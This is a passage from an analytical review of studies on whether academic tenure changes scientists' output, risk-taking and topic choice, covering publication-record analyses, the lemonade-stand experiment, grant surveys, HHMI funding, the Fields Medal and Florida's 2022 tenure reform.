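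Hit papers made up a smaller share of professors' papers after tenure, and professors tended to publish their most cited paper before tenure. By contrast, in random samples of other scientists and among scientists at US government agencies, the most cited paper was equally likely to come at any point in a scientist's sequence of papers.

One explanation is that the approaching decision pushes people to do their best work. Another is that tenure committees choose people who have just had a success. Suppose that each of 1,000 candidates has a 30% chance of publishing a hit in any five-year period. The committees give tenure to all 300 who had a hit and to half of the other 700. Of the 650 people with tenure, 46% had a hit in the five years before it, but only 30% will have one in the five years after. The hit rate falls by about a third even though nobody's chance of a hit has changed. Government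 scientists would show no such fall, because they weren't chosen for the sample based on a recent hit. The study includes only people who won tenure, so it cannot separate this selection effect from a real decline.

Tripodi and colleagues interpret rising novelty and falling hit rates together as a sign of riskier research. But in Uzzi and colleagues' data, novel papers were more likely to be hits. Among papers whose references were otherwise conventional, 9.11% of the novel ones were hits, compared with 5.82% of the rest. Among less conventional papers, the figures were 5.33% and 2.05%. If professors' papers had become slightly more novel after tenure and nothing else had changed, their hit rate should have gone up.

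Riskier research should also produce both more papers that hardly anyone cites and more very large successes. The study reports hit rates and average citations, which don't show whether both became more common. It therefore leaves open whether professors take more gambles like Brandt's untested way of reading scans. Five years may be too short for a risky project to succeed, in which case the fall in hits would be weak evidence about the long-term value of exploring.

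### Whether tenure caused the changes

The best evidence that tenure itself matters comes from the number of papers professors published. Some professors in the sample won tenure six years after their doctorate and others as many as 14 years after, but in each group output stopped rising at about the time of tenure. If the change were due only to age or experience, it should have come at the same point in everyone's career.

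By contrast, the study found "no obvious sharp break at tenure" in novelty, and the paper states that its comparisons do not establish cause and effect. Tripodi was less cautious in Physics World's *Tenured scientists in the US slow down and produce less impactful work*, saying the results show that tenure "allows scientists to take more risks".

A gradual rise over a career, unrelated to tenure, could by itself produce the novelty result. The supplement reports that the share of novel papers was 1.6 percentage points higher in the five years after tenure than in the five years before. The midpoints of those periods are six years apart, so a steady rise of about 0.26 points a year would produce the same difference. The analysis behind that figure does not adjust for career age.

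The finding about new topics has a similar weakness, because researchers start new topics throughout their careers. If a professor starts new topics at random moments, on average once every five years, the chance of at least one in a given five years is 1 − *e*⁻¹, or about 63%. This is close to the two thirds that Tripodi and colleagues found after tenure. The rate is an assumption, but the example shows that a large share of professors could start new topics after tenure even if tenure had no effect.

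Researchers can check for this with a placebo test, which here means dividing careers at a date when nothing happened. For instance, they could split the same professors' records three years before tenure and count how many started a new topic in the years that followed. A share well below two thirds would make tenure look more important. Neither the paper nor its supplement reports such a test. The random reshuffling of papers is not a substitute, because it shows only that novelty tends to come late in the eleven years, not that the tenure year is special.

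There is also reason to expect professors to change topics more after tenure even if tenure itself has no effect. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* followed 3,420 physicists who had each published at least 50 papers, without regard to tenure. They became more likely to switch topics from one paper to the next until about the twentieth year of their careers, and less likely after that. Most people in Tripodi and colleagues' sample won tenure between six and 14 years after their doctorate, when switching would normally still be increasing. The physicists were unusually productive and many probably worked outside the United States, so their careers are only a rough guide to those of American professors.

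### The four comparison groups

To find out whether the pattern in output is peculiar to tenure, Tripodi and colleagues compared the tenured professors with four groups of other researchers:

- about 1,500 people who had not won tenure by the end of the study, each matched to a tenured professor with a doctorate from the same year and subfield
- people with American doctorates who had moved to Britain, Germany or France, matched in a similar way
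- people with American doctorates who worked for US government agencies, also matched by year and field
- staff at the two universities with personnel records whose jobs could not lead to tenure

Output changed smoothly in all four groups, without the sharp turn seen at tenure. The turn is therefore unlikely to come simply from years since the doctorate, or from something that happened to everyone in a field at the same time.

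The comparisons with other groups are weaker evidence about which part of the tenure system is responsible. Many academics in Europe have permanent posts, so the comparison with them may reflect the deadline that American candidates face more than job security. The other groups also differ from tenured professors in ways that affect output. Staff who cannot get tenure often have heavier teaching duties, and the people who had not won tenure presumably include some whose research was going badly.

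The way the study lines up careers is another problem. Universities tend to promote people after a productive spell, so output is likely to be high just before promotion. The study lines up the tenured professors by the year of their promotion, which makes a shared peak visible. A scientist in Germany might have a similar peak before promotion, but promotions in the comparison groups fall in different years, so averaging would flatten the peaks. A fairer comparison would line up the Europeans by the year they got a permanent post.

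The main limitation for changes of direction is that the study compared how much people in these groups published and how unequal their output was, but not new topics or novelty. Scientists in Europe or in government laboratories may therefore take up new topics just as often at the same stage of their careers. The study had already collected these people's publication lists, so sorting those papers into topics in the same way would probably show whether they do.

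## Smaller publication studies that disagree, and the difficulty of separating tenure from age

Two smaller studies of what professors do after tenure have conflicting findings. Brogaard and colleagues found that economists published fewer highly cited papers and were no more likely than before to enter new areas. Franzoni and Rossi-Lamastra (2017), in *Academic tenure, risk-taking and the diversification of scientific research*, found that scientists spread their work over more themes. The findings conflict largely because the studies measure a change of direction differently. In both studies, the effect of tenure is also hard to separate from that of age, because professors get older as they move through the tenure system.

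### Economists after tenure

Brogaard and colleagues used CVs and archived department websites to trace the careers of everyone who worked in a top-50 American economics or finance department between 1996 and 2014. They found 2,763 people, of whom 2,092 won tenure before 2014. Their main results cover the 980 who won tenure before 2004 and whose papers they could follow from five years before tenure to ten years after it. Tripodi and colleagues followed their professors for half as long after tenure. Brogaard and colleagues counted papers in 51 leading economics and finance journals and divided the credit for each paper equally among its authors.

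They counted a paper as a hit, which they called a "home run", if it was among the 10% most cited economics and finance papers of its year, and as a "bomb" if it was among the 10% least cited. Papers and hits per year both peaked around the tenure year, and each fell by about 30% over the next two years. From the second year after tenure to the tenth, papers fell by a further 15% and hits by a further 35%, while bombs rose by 35%. The chance that a paper was a hit fell from 20% in the tenure year to 15% ten years later.

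The authors put little weight on the first two years, because universities tend to grant tenure just after a success, and some decline afterward is normal. By the third year, the papers that won someone tenure had probably all come out, so the authors attribute the later decline mainly to economists taking fewer risks.

The later decline remained in several checks. It was the same size, 15% for papers and 35% for hits, among 333 people who started at ten elite universities. With a stricter cut-off of the top 5%, hits fell by 29% in the first two years and by a further 32% in the next eight. Because original work can take a long time to be recognized, another check covered only people tenured by 1994, whose papers had at least ten years to gather citations. The later declines were again 15% and 35%.

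The chance that a paper was a hit fell somewhat less after tenure at private universities than at public ones. At private universities, it rose by 7% in the first two years after tenure and then fell by 22%. At public ones, it fell by 11% and then by 33%. Private universities have more freedom over pay and conditions, so Brogaard and colleagues see this difference as weak evidence that better contracts could reduce the decline.

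### What more risk would look like

In a 2017 draft, Brogaard and colleagues checked whether great successes and failures both became more common after tenure, as they would if research became riskier. They found that only failures did. But a fall in great successes could also be a sign of more risk, if the new projects rarely succeed.

Suppose that 15% of Brandt's ordinary projects become hits. If she replaces some of them with her untested way of reading scans, which has a 20% chance of success, she will have more hits and more failures. If she replaces them with work on deceptive AI, where her chance is only 10%, she will have fewer hits and more failures. In the second case she is taking more risk than before, but her record looks like that of the economists, and also like that of someone who has stopped trying.

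Papers with middling citations help distinguish greater risk-taking from weaker work. If researchers take more risks, middling papers should become rarer and papers at both extremes more common. If their work simply gets weaker, papers should slide down the whole ranking, so that the better the category, the more it shrinks. The economists' papers followed this second pattern. Brogaard and colleagues sorted them into six bands by citations and compared each band with its level in the tenure year. Ten years after tenure, the least-cited band, "bombs", was highest relative to its tenure-year level, the next-worst band came second, and so on up to "hits", which had fallen furthest.

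This is fairly good evidence against widespread gambling, though some kinds would not show up in it. A project that fails completely produces no paper, so it isn't counted as a bomb. Very bold projects might succeed so rarely that their effect would show only among the top 1% of papers, or an even smaller group. Brogaard and colleagues have made their data public, so other economists could check whether papers at that level became more common while ordinary hits became rarer.

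The economists' hits were rarer in years six to ten than in years one to five. If their hit rates had dropped only temporarily while they learned new subjects, the rates should have started to recover within ten years, so the timing doesn't fit that explanation either.

### New areas, new topics and wider interests

Brogaard and colleagues also tested directly whether economists branched out. They checked whether each of 16,280 papers from the first 15 years of people's careers had a coauthor, journal or subject area (such as finance or labor economics) that was new to its author. They adjusted for calendar year, years spent as a professor, and how many coauthors, journals or areas the person already had, since someone who has published in most areas has few left to enter.

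In a comparison of different people at the same career stage, papers by those with tenure were 5.3 percentage points less likely to be in a new journal and 4.1 points less likely to be in a new area. Comparing each professor's papers with that same professor's earlier ones instead showed increases of 1.2 and 0.9 points, too small to distinguish from chance. New coauthors were about equally common with and without tenure in both comparisons.

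The authors read the first comparison as weak evidence that tenured economists branch out less. A selection effect is more likely, given the result of the second. People who won tenure early had probably explored fewer areas all along, like the steady researchers in the hypothetical example of 1,000 candidates. The second comparison is the better guide to what tenure does, and it doesn't rule out a modest effect. Within the usual margin of error, tenure could have raised the chance of entering a new area by nearly 3 percentage points.

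These subject areas are broad, and the authors assigned them by journal. A labor economist who turned from minimum wages to remote work would not have moved at all if she kept publishing in the same places. Franzoni and Rossi-Lamastra used a finer method. They followed 562 scientists over 15 years and had an algorithm sort each person's papers into themes by their text. They then calculated the Blau index,

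B = 1 − Σ *p*ₖ²,

where *p*ₖ is the share of a person's papers on theme *k*. The index is 0 for someone who works on a single theme. For Brandt, with half her papers on tumour scans and half on image compression, it is 0.5. If she adds deceptive AI and divides her papers equally among the three, it rises to 0.67. Comparing scientists with themselves over time, Franzoni and Rossi-Lamastra found that tenure was associated with a higher index.

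That result supports the standard argument for tenure, but only for researchers who add topics. If Brandt gave up compression and spent the same time on deceptive AI, her index would stay at 0.5. A specialist who switched completely from one theme to another would stay at 0.

The index also tends to rise when people publish more. Suppose each of Brandt's papers is equally likely to be on either of her two themes. Her index would average 0.375 over four papers and 0.45 over ten, with no change in her interests. Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, also object that diversity measures in general grow with the length of a career and the number of papers. Any comparison of people before and after tenure has to allow for this.

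*The effects of gender, age and academic rank on research diversification* (Abramo and D'Angelo, 2018) studied all Italian science professors from 2004 to 2008. It measured diversification by how many fields each person worked in, how much of their work was diversified, and how closely related the fields were. These measures can give different results, since one stray paper in each of four fields would raise the first a good deal and the second much less. The study analyzed academic rank and age together, which helps to separate the effects of seniority from those of age. But rank is a poor substitute for tenure, because promotion from associate to full professor raises someone's standing without making a permanent job any more secure.

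The table shows how three measures would treat two invented economists, the one who turned to remote work and another who leaves economics for AI safety and publishes in computer science.

| Measure | From minimum wages to remote work, in the same journals | From economics to AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| New journal area (Brogaard and colleagues) | No change | Her new papers are missing from the data, so she seems to publish less |
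| Spread across themes (Franzoni and Rossi-Lamastra) | Wider, if she keeps up some of the old work | Wider at first, then narrower again if she drops economics |
| Groups of papers with shared references (Tripodi and colleagues) | A new topic, if the two literatures differ enough | A new topic, if she publishes enough on it |

Brogaard and colleagues counted only publications in economics and finance journals, so they would have recorded an economist's move into AI safety as a fall in output if the new work appeared elsewhere. Such moves were probably too rare to explain much of the decline they found, but their study can't show that none happened.

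The studies also measured different things. Tripodi and colleagues counted how many professors started a new topic after tenure, while Brogaard and colleagues tested whether economists entered new areas more often after tenure than before. Someone who takes up new topics at the same rate before and after tenure would count as changing direction only in the first study.

Tripodi and colleagues also found a decline in output in economics and business, so they don't really conflict with Brogaard and colleagues on that point. They found no decline in computer science, so results for economists are a poor guide to that field. The two studies also measured risk differently. Tripodi and colleagues used how unusual a paper's references were, while Brogaard and colleagues used how many citations it received.

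### Changes that come with age

In the United States, professors usually get tenure in their thirties or early forties, when their research habits are changing anyway. *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008) found that from about age 41, professors cite steadily older literature. If a professor who got tenure at 38 starts to rely on older work a few years later, researchers who line up careers by tenure date could easily mistake this for an effect of tenure.

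In a far larger and more recent study, published in *Science* in 2026, Cui, Lin, Wu and Evans followed 12.5 million researchers who published between 1960 and 2020, measuring age by years since first publication. Steimer (2026) reports in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* that the team found that novelty rises with age while disruption, the replacement of established ideas with new ones, falls. The average age of the works a scientist cites also rises by about a month for each year of their career.

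Most of these scientists never had American tenure, so the small rise in novelty that Tripodi and colleagues found after tenure may well be part of a trend that comes with age.

In an earlier paper, *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (2022), three of the same researchers, Cui, Wu and Evans, found that the average age of the works scientists cite rises from 8 to 12 years over a 40-year career. Scientists also repeat more of their topics from one year to the next as their careers progress, until this levels off. Those who changed topics, moved to new institutions or worked with younger coauthors cited newer literature than those who did not. Changing direction may keep people up to date, or people who keep up may be more willing to change. Cited works were about 7 years old on average in computer science and nearly 13 in mathematics, so an established computer scientist's knowledge probably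 goes out of date sooner than a mathematician's.

The finding on disruption is less secure than the one on references. Researchers measure disruption by looking at later papers and counting those that cite only the paper in question (*a*), those that cite both it and its references (*b*), and those that cite only its references (*c*). The index is

D = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*).

A high disruption score is supposed to mean that a paper has displaced the work it built on. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, argue that citation habits alone could produce a high score. If only three later papers cite a paper or its references, and two cite the paper alone while the third cites both, the score is 0.33, although nobody would call the paper a breakthrough. Using the data from the *Science* article, they found that Iraq and Nigeria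 had the largest shares of disruptive papers, at 57.5% and 56%. China's share was 26.9%, although its researchers were at about the same career stage.

These results make it hard to believe that the index measures originality across countries. They are weaker evidence about changes within one person's career, where language and national citation habits vary less. But a falling score could still reflect how older scientists cite and are cited as much as what they discover.

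Larrègue and Gingras also dispute a claim more directly about tenure. When mandatory retirement for American professors ended in 1994, those with tenure could keep their posts for as long as they could do the job. The *Science* article compares the United States with Britain and concludes that this change caused American scientists to cite older work. Its estimates were statistically significant only for 1998 and 1999, when the difference was about 0.3 years. Larrègue and Gingras found that references had been getting older in both countries since long before 1994. In another database, cited works in science, engineering and medicine averaged 10 years old in the United States and 9.9 in Britain between 1995 and 2024. The evidence that retirement rules affected the age of cited work is therefore weak.

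Age also affects some people much more than others. Lin and colleagues measured how quickly scientists enter new fields by fitting *F* ~ *N*^β, where *F* is the number of fields a person has worked in after *N* papers. Herbert Simon, who worked in psychology, economics and computer science, has a β of 0.72, so each time his number of papers doubled, his number of fields grew by a factor of about 1.65. For the physicist Giovanni Abbiendi, who has a β of 0.23, the factor was only 1.17.

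Among 87,419 scientists with careers of at least forty years, the chance of writing a highly disruptive paper fell with age in every group. But the quarter with the highest β, who also published fewer papers, were about as likely to write one late in their careers as the quarter with the lowest β were at the start. The study relies on the same disputed index, and it calculates β from a whole career, so someone who kept exploring at 60 counts as an explorer at 30. Still, it suggests that differences between people can matter as much as decades of ageing, so a study of tenure has to account for both.

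An unadjusted count of new fields can mislead because β is below 1 in this relation, so new fields become rarer as papers accumulate. Even someone like Simon enters new fields about half as often per paper around the hundredth paper as around the tenth. A professor whose rate held steady after tenure would therefore be exploring more than expected, so Brogaard and colleagues were right to adjust for the number of areas people had already entered.

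### Separating tenure from age

Because professors win tenure at different times, publication records can help separate the effect of tenure from that of years since the doctorate. If everyone won tenure six years after the doctorate, no publication record could separate its effect from that of reaching the seventh year. Suppose Brandt wins tenure after six years and her colleague Lund after nine. The table gives the share of their papers on topics new to them.

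| Years since doctorate | Brandt | Lund |
|---|---|---|
| 4–6 | 20% (no tenure) | 10% (no tenure) |
| 7–9 | 30% (tenure) | 16% (no tenure) |
| 10–12 | 33% (tenure) | 23% (tenure) |

In years 7–9, Brandt is 14 points ahead of Lund, but she was already 10 points ahead before either had tenure. Comparing each person with their own past removes that lasting difference, an adjustment economists call a fixed effect. Brandt's share rose by 10 points when she got tenure, while Lund's rose by 6 over the same years without it. If age and experience would also have raised Brandt's share by 6 points, tenure accounts for the other 4. The estimate is also 4 points in the next period, when Lund's share rises by 7 points as he gets tenure and Brandt's rises by 3.

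The method assumes that Brandt and Lund would have changed at the same pace without tenure, but they might not have. Lund may have come up for tenure late because his research was going badly, and he may have stuck to safe topics while he waited. Part of the 4 points would then come from the pressure on Lund rather than from Brandt's freedom.

The comparison can also mislead if tenure's effect grows over time. Suppose tenure adds 4 points at first but 10 after a few years, once a professor has learned a new field. Brandt's share in years 10–12 would then be 39%, a rise of 9 points, while Lund's would still rise by 7. Subtracting Brandt's rise from Lund's would suggest that tenure reduces exploration by 2 points, even though tenure increases it. Brogaard and colleagues' regressions on branching out estimate a single effect for all years with tenure, so they could miss an effect that grows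 this way.

For output and hits, they used the differences in timing more simply, much as Tripodi and colleagues did for output. The groups of economists who won tenure after five, six or seven years each peaked around their own tenure date, although the pattern was less clear in the smaller groups that took longer. This counts against age as the only cause of the peak, but not against selection.

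The later decline, on which the argument about risk depends, is harder to separate from the effect of age. A professor's age, the calendar year and the time since tenure all increase together, so fixed effects for people and calendar years cannot determine the cause of a steady decline. The size of the estimate also depends heavily on the adjustments. After adjustment for calendar year alone, the economists published 0.19 fewer papers a year in years six to ten than in the tenure year. With fixed effects for people added, the decline was 0.37 papers a year.

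The 2016 draft of the economists' study reported similar patterns around promotion to full professor, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Does tenure encourage risk-taking?* (2016). The published abstract omits this result. Most of these people already had tenure, so greater job security cannot explain their decline. It may have come from having no further promotion to work for, from age, or from universities again promoting people just after a success.

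## Experiments and natural experiments with grants, prizes and job contracts

It is hard to isolate the effect of tenure from publication records because no university awards it by lottery. According to an article from Emory Law, a controlled experiment would need two groups of faculty who were equal in every respect, including intelligence and credentials. Assigning tenure at random among many professors would make the groups similar enough, but it is hard to imagine a university agreeing to that. Economists have instead randomized conditions that resemble parts of tenure, such as the threat of dismissal in a game or the length of a hypothetical grant. They have also studied what happened when real scientists received money from funders unusually willing to wait for results, won a major prize or lost some of their legal protection.

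### Dismissal in a laboratory game

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) used a computer game to test Manso's theory that people explore more when they are not penalized for early failure and are rewarded for later success. Paid volunteers at a Harvard laboratory each ran an imaginary lemonade stand for 20 rounds. In each round they chose a location, a price, and the lemonade's color, sugar and lemon content.

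A letter from the stand's previous manager recommended selling sour, expensive green lemonade in the business district. The advice was sound, but the manager had never tried another location. The most profitable strategy was to sell sweet, cheap pink lemonade at the school. Participants who moved there could expect lower profits at first, because they had to make large changes to at least two other choices before they earned as much as they would have with the manager's strategy. Those who stayed in the business district could make small gains by adjusting the recipe.

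Each participant got one of five pay schemes at random. One group earned a fixed wage, and another earned half of its profits throughout. A third group earned nothing for the first ten rounds and half of its profits from rounds 11 to 20, so early failures did not reduce its pay. The last two groups had the same deal, but the game ended after round ten for anyone who had made less than 800 francs, the game's currency. In one of these groups, anyone dismissed this way received 250 francs ($2.50) in compensation.

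| Pay scheme | Share of rounds 1–10 spent outside the business district | Share of people at the school in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 51% | 40% |
| Half of profits from rounds 11–20 | 82% | about 80% |
| The same, with a threat of dismissal | 47% | 45% |
| The same, with a threat and compensation | 59% | 65% |

The threat of dismissal cut early exploration from 82% of rounds to 47%, about the level under ordinary performance pay, so it eliminated the benefit of tolerating early failure. The figures for the last round exclude people whose game ended early, but those for rounds 1–10 include everyone. The experiment assigned the threat at random, so it provides much more direct evidence than publication records can that fear of losing a position discourages exploration.

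Even $2.50 of compensation restored some of the exploration. An academic who could easily find a well-paid job at a company has similar financial protection, so tenure may matter less to a computer scientist like Brandt than to a historian, who has fewer other job options.

Ederer and Manso also measured how much each participant disliked risk. Among those who faced dismissal without compensation, the more risk-averse people explored less and were less likely to end up at the school. Risk aversion made no clear difference among people on a fixed wage. If professors are similar, job security should change the behavior of risk-averse people most, since those who are comfortable with risk would try new things anyway.

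The fixed-wage group is the closest to a tenured professor whose salary does not depend on results. Its members were less likely to find the school than people who could fail early and still profit later, partly because they made less effort. They averaged 24 seconds per decision, compared with about 30 in the groups with a share of the profits, and several said afterward that they had tried to finish with as little work as possible. Others recorded every choice although they had nothing to gain. When people have security but no later reward, their effort seems to depend a good deal on personal motivation, as the economic models would suggest.

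A smaller experiment with 30 people followed Manso's two-period model exactly. In each period, participants could stay at home, search a mountain that yielded gold half the time, or search an unknown mountain that was either rich in both periods or worthless in both. By the formula given earlier, the unknown mountain is worth trying first if its chance of being rich is above 33%, and Ederer and Manso set it at 35%. Under a contract that paid a share of the gold only in the second period, 24 of the 30 tried the unknown mountain first. Only nine did so when the contract paid a share in both periods, and three when the wage was fixed.

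When the unknown mountain offered a 5% chance of riches, only two people tried it under the contract that paid late, and 17 stayed at home. Tolerance for failure led people to explore when they had a promising option and otherwise to idle. This suggests that job security has little effect on whether a professor enters a field where she sees no realistic chance of success.

The lemonade game is a limited guide to the tenure track because participants could earn the 800 francs they needed by following the manager's advice. Ederer and Manso note that their prediction depends crucially on this. If the safe strategy had been certain to fall short, the threat of dismissal would have given people a reason to gamble. Similarly, if Brandt's department will give her tenure for a steady run of papers on tumour scans, she should avoid risk until the decision. But if the committee wants something brilliant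 and she knows her usual papers won't do, trying the untested method can't hurt her chances. The tenure track could therefore encourage either caution or risk-taking, depending on what the department requires.

The game also lasted about an hour, and Ederer and Manso designed it so that exploring would be worthwhile. Researchers in Shanghai and Singapore are repeating part of the experiment and plan to finish in April 2026, according to the AEA RCT Registry entry *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"*. They plan to test the first three pay schemes but not the threat of dismissal, which is the part most relevant to tenure.

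### Imaginary grants for real professors

Myers and Tham (2023) asked academics a related question in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*. They emailed about 130,000 professors at roughly 150 large American research institutions. The final sample had 4,175 professors who do research, in fields from medicine to history, and 59% of them had tenure.

Each respondent imagined receiving a grant, without applying for it, that they could spend on any research project. Myers and Tham randomly varied the amount from $100,000 to $2 million and the duration from two to ten years. Respondents then chose from a list of five the two most important changes the grant would let them make. The table shows the percentage who chose each change and how that percentage varied with the grant's amount and duration.

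| Change | Share choosing it | Effect of one log point more time (percentage points) | Effect of one log point more money (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge ongoing projects | 61% | +1.8 | +2.6 |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% | +1.2 | +1.7 |
| Work faster | 36% | −5.6 | −2.5 |
| Pursue projects less related to current work | 33% | +0.8 | −1.6 |
| Improve accuracy or reliability | 17% | +1.8 | −0.3 |

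A log point here is an increase of one in the natural logarithm, which means multiplying by about 2.72, so a three-year grant would become one of just over eight years. Doubling a grant's length adds about 0.69 log points, so the effect of doubling is about two thirds of the figure in the table.

Most of these effects are small enough to be due to chance. Making ten comparisons raises the odds that at least one will look striking by chance, and after Myers and Tham adjusted for this, only three effects were clear. Longer grants and larger grants both made speed less of a priority for professors, and larger grants also made them more inclined to expand their existing work.

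On average, longer grants did not make professors noticeably more willing to take risks. But the effect varied between professors by more than chance would explain, and tenure status was the best predictor of that variation. One log point of extra grant time raised the share choosing riskier projects by about 10 percentage points more among tenured professors than among those without tenure.

The 10 points are the gap between tenured and untenured professors, which is larger than the effect on tenured professors alone. If the average effect is 1.2 points and 59% of the sample has tenure, a 10-point gap implies an effect of about +5 for tenured professors and −5 for untenured ones. This calculation is rough because the average and the gap come from different statistical methods, and the true effect on untenured professors may well be zero. On these numbers, doubling the length of a grant would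 make a tenured professor 3 to 4 points more likely to put risk among her two priorities.

A plausible reason for the gap is that a long grant is of limited use to someone who will soon come up for tenure. If Brandt receives seven years of funding two years before her review, she still needs results within two years. Once she has tenure, the same grant would let her keep her postdoc and technician through several years of failed attempts. Job security and secure funding may therefore work best together, because a researcher needs to keep both her job and her staff while a risky project is failing.

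But the survey randomized only the grants, not tenure. Tenured professors are also older and better known on average, and have more equipment and more established teams. Myers and Tham acknowledge that reputation or resources could explain the gap just as plausibly as job security. An untenured professor with a similar reputation and resources might respond to a long grant in the same way.

Of the five options, pursuing less related projects is the closest to entering a field such as AI safety, and duration had no clear effect on it. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 4 for each log point of duration. Myers and Tham found no significant sign that the effect varied with tenure or any other personal characteristic. More time seems to have made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but no more willing to leave their usual subjects. Brandt, for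 example, could use a long grant to try the untested way of reading tumour scans without ever working on deceptive AI.

Larger grants, if anything, made researchers less likely to change direction. Raising a grant from $100,000 to $2 million (three log points) would lower the share choosing less related projects by about 5 percentage points, though this could be chance, given the number of comparisons. Myers and Tham suggest that new projects need specialized people or equipment that even a rich laboratory cannot obtain quickly. With $2 million, Brandt could within months hire two more people to work on tumour scans, but a postdoc who knows how to test AI systems for deception might be much harder to find.

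The survey also required everyone to choose exactly two changes, so a grant that made one option less attractive pushed people toward the others. As a result, the effects in each column add up to zero, apart from rounding. The figures therefore describe people's priorities but don't measure how much exploring they would do. A professor with $2 million might rank new directions low and still spend more on them than a colleague with $100,000 who ranks them first.

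Professors may also act differently from how they say they would. They know that scientists are supposed to admire risk, and they can say they would take more of it without having to do so. A real project involves students who need papers and reviewers who may reject the work. Even a sincere plan to take risks can fall short, as when Bank of America's innovation team had far fewer failures than it had planned for. Myers and Tham found that the salaries people reported were close to public records where these existed, so most respondents probably answered carefully, but careful respondents can still be wrong about what they would do with money they have never had.

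Only 3.3% of the people emailed completed the survey. Respondents had similar publications and funding to those who didn't complete it, and Myers and Tham used randomly assigned reminders and rewards to adjust for less visible differences. The low response rate is probably a smaller problem than the survey's use of hypothetical money.

In another part of the survey, respondents stated the amount that would make a shorter grant and a longer one equally attractive. They were willing to give up about $57,000, or 7% of the average grant, for each additional year. If short grants were the main obstacle to bolder work, professors would probably give up more than that for longer ones. They may assume that they can renew a grant or find another, so a longer one would add little security.

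### Patient funding for biomedical scientists

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, studied what scientists did with real research funding. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder, appoints biomedical researchers as investigators for several years at a time and lets them change their plans as they go. It tolerates early failure and renews the appointments of people who succeed in the long run. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder, pays for projects that scientists describe in advance, reviews them sooner and is less forgiving about renewals. This contrast is close to the one in Manso's model.

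The researchers compared Howard Hughes investigators with NIH-funded scientists who had similarly impressive early careers. They estimated that the appointment increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number among the most cited 1% by 96%. Investigators also had more failures. After adjustment for the papers' age, they were 35% more likely to publish papers cited less than their own least cited earlier work. They were also more likely to change the direction of their research.

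The investigators had more papers at both extremes, a pattern that Brogaard and colleagues looked for among tenured economists and did not find. This suggests that the investigators were taking more risks and hadn't simply become better or worse at research. The failures are somewhat weaker evidence than the successes, because anyone who publishes 39% more papers can expect some more failures.

Selection is still a concern, because the institute chooses its investigators through a demanding competition, and its reviewers can see things that are missing from publication records, such as an exciting new project that is about to produce results. Scientists with such projects would have changed direction and published highly cited work on ordinary grants too. Selection explains the failures less easily, since reviewers who were only good at spotting future stars would presumably have picked people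 with few failures.

Howard Hughes investigators also receive more money than a typical NIH grant provides, along with prestige and more freedom in how they spend it. The study cannot show which of these changed their research. The amount of money seems unlikely to explain the changes of direction, judging by Myers and Tham's survey, in which larger grants made respondents slightly less interested in new directions. But that survey only covered grants of up to $2 million, and few of its respondents were as eminent as Howard Hughes investigators.

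The effect is also unlikely to come from greater job security. Myers and Tham point out that the scientists in the study, including those on NIH grants, probably had tenure or were clearly on the way to it. The investigators gained security for their laboratories. If the estimates are right, elite scientists with secure jobs explored less on ordinary grants than they would have with patient funding, so tenure alone was not enough to bring about that extra exploration, at least in a field where research depends on expensive laboratories.

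### Mathematicians after the Fields Medal

Mathematicians need far less money, so it is easier to separate the effect of standing from that of funding in their careers. The Fields Medal, among the highest honors in mathematics, goes every four years to a handful of mathematicians no older than 40. The economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran compared winners with contenders, mathematicians of similar achievement who had not won. The two groups published at about the same rate until the year of the award, but the winners published less afterward.

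Winners became more likely to take up topics unrelated to their earlier work, according to *Prizes and Productivity*, a summary from NBER, the American economics institute that first released the study. Papers in an unfamiliar field take longer to prepare, which, judging by the data, accounts for about half of the fall in output. The other half might come from less effort, or from the lectures and committees that come with fame.

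Most of the medalists and contenders presumably had secure posts before the medal was awarded, so a further gain in job security can't explain much of the difference between them. The medal also added to the winners' reputations. A Fields medalist can publish little for five years, or write a mediocre paper in an unfamiliar subject, without anyone concluding that she was never very good. In Gross and Bergstrom's terms, the medal guarantees a part of the wage that tenure leaves at risk.

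Another explanation is that competing for the medal discourages exploration, and winners no longer have to compete. A 35-year-old mathematician with a chance at the medal has good reason to stay with what she does best. But contenders who became too old to win also stopped competing for it, and they did not change direction as much as the winners did. They may still have been competing for prizes with no age limit. Even so, the comparison suggests that recognition did more to free people to explore than the end of the competition did.

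*Is There a Curse of the Fields Medal?* (Kollár 2015), a playful reply written by a mathematician for his colleagues, raises two serious difficulties. The medals are so few that a young researcher's chance of winning one is virtually zero, so any estimate rests on a few dozen exceptional people. The medals are also not awarded at random: the committee may favor mathematicians who have just solved the great problem of their area, and those winners would have more reason than the other contenders to look for something else to do.

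David Mumford, who won the Fields Medal in 1974 for work in algebraic geometry, moved into computer vision about a decade later. That delay makes it hard to tell whether the medal led to the move. Many other moves by medalists were between branches of mathematics and would have taken less retraining.

Borjas and Doran caution that other prizes may have different effects, because the Fields Medal comes when winners are still young and have decades to use what they learn in a new field. The medal resembles tenure in this respect, but unlike tenure, which is routine among established professors, it changes what other people think of the winner's ability.

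### Changes to the law and to job contracts

The most direct natural experiment would be a change in tenure itself. *The Law of Tenure in the Era of Trump* (Klein, 2025) describes a growing number of bills from Republican-controlled state governments, starting in 2015, to weaken or abolish tenure. Some would have banned it, and others introduced new reviews of professors who already had it.

*Fight or Flight* (Quach and Yu, 2025) studies one of these laws, which Florida passed in 2022 to subject tenured professors at public universities to regular reviews. Quach and Yu describe their paper as the first empirical evaluation of a major reform that weakened tenure. They compared the change in Florida with the change in nearby states over the same years. More professors left their universities after the reform, especially highly productive ones, and newly hired professors published less than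 earlier recruits had. They detected no rise in output among professors who stayed.

If professors slow down because nobody can fire them, a credible threat of dismissal should speed them up. There was no sign of this in Florida, but only three years passed between the law and the paper, and research often takes longer than that to appear.

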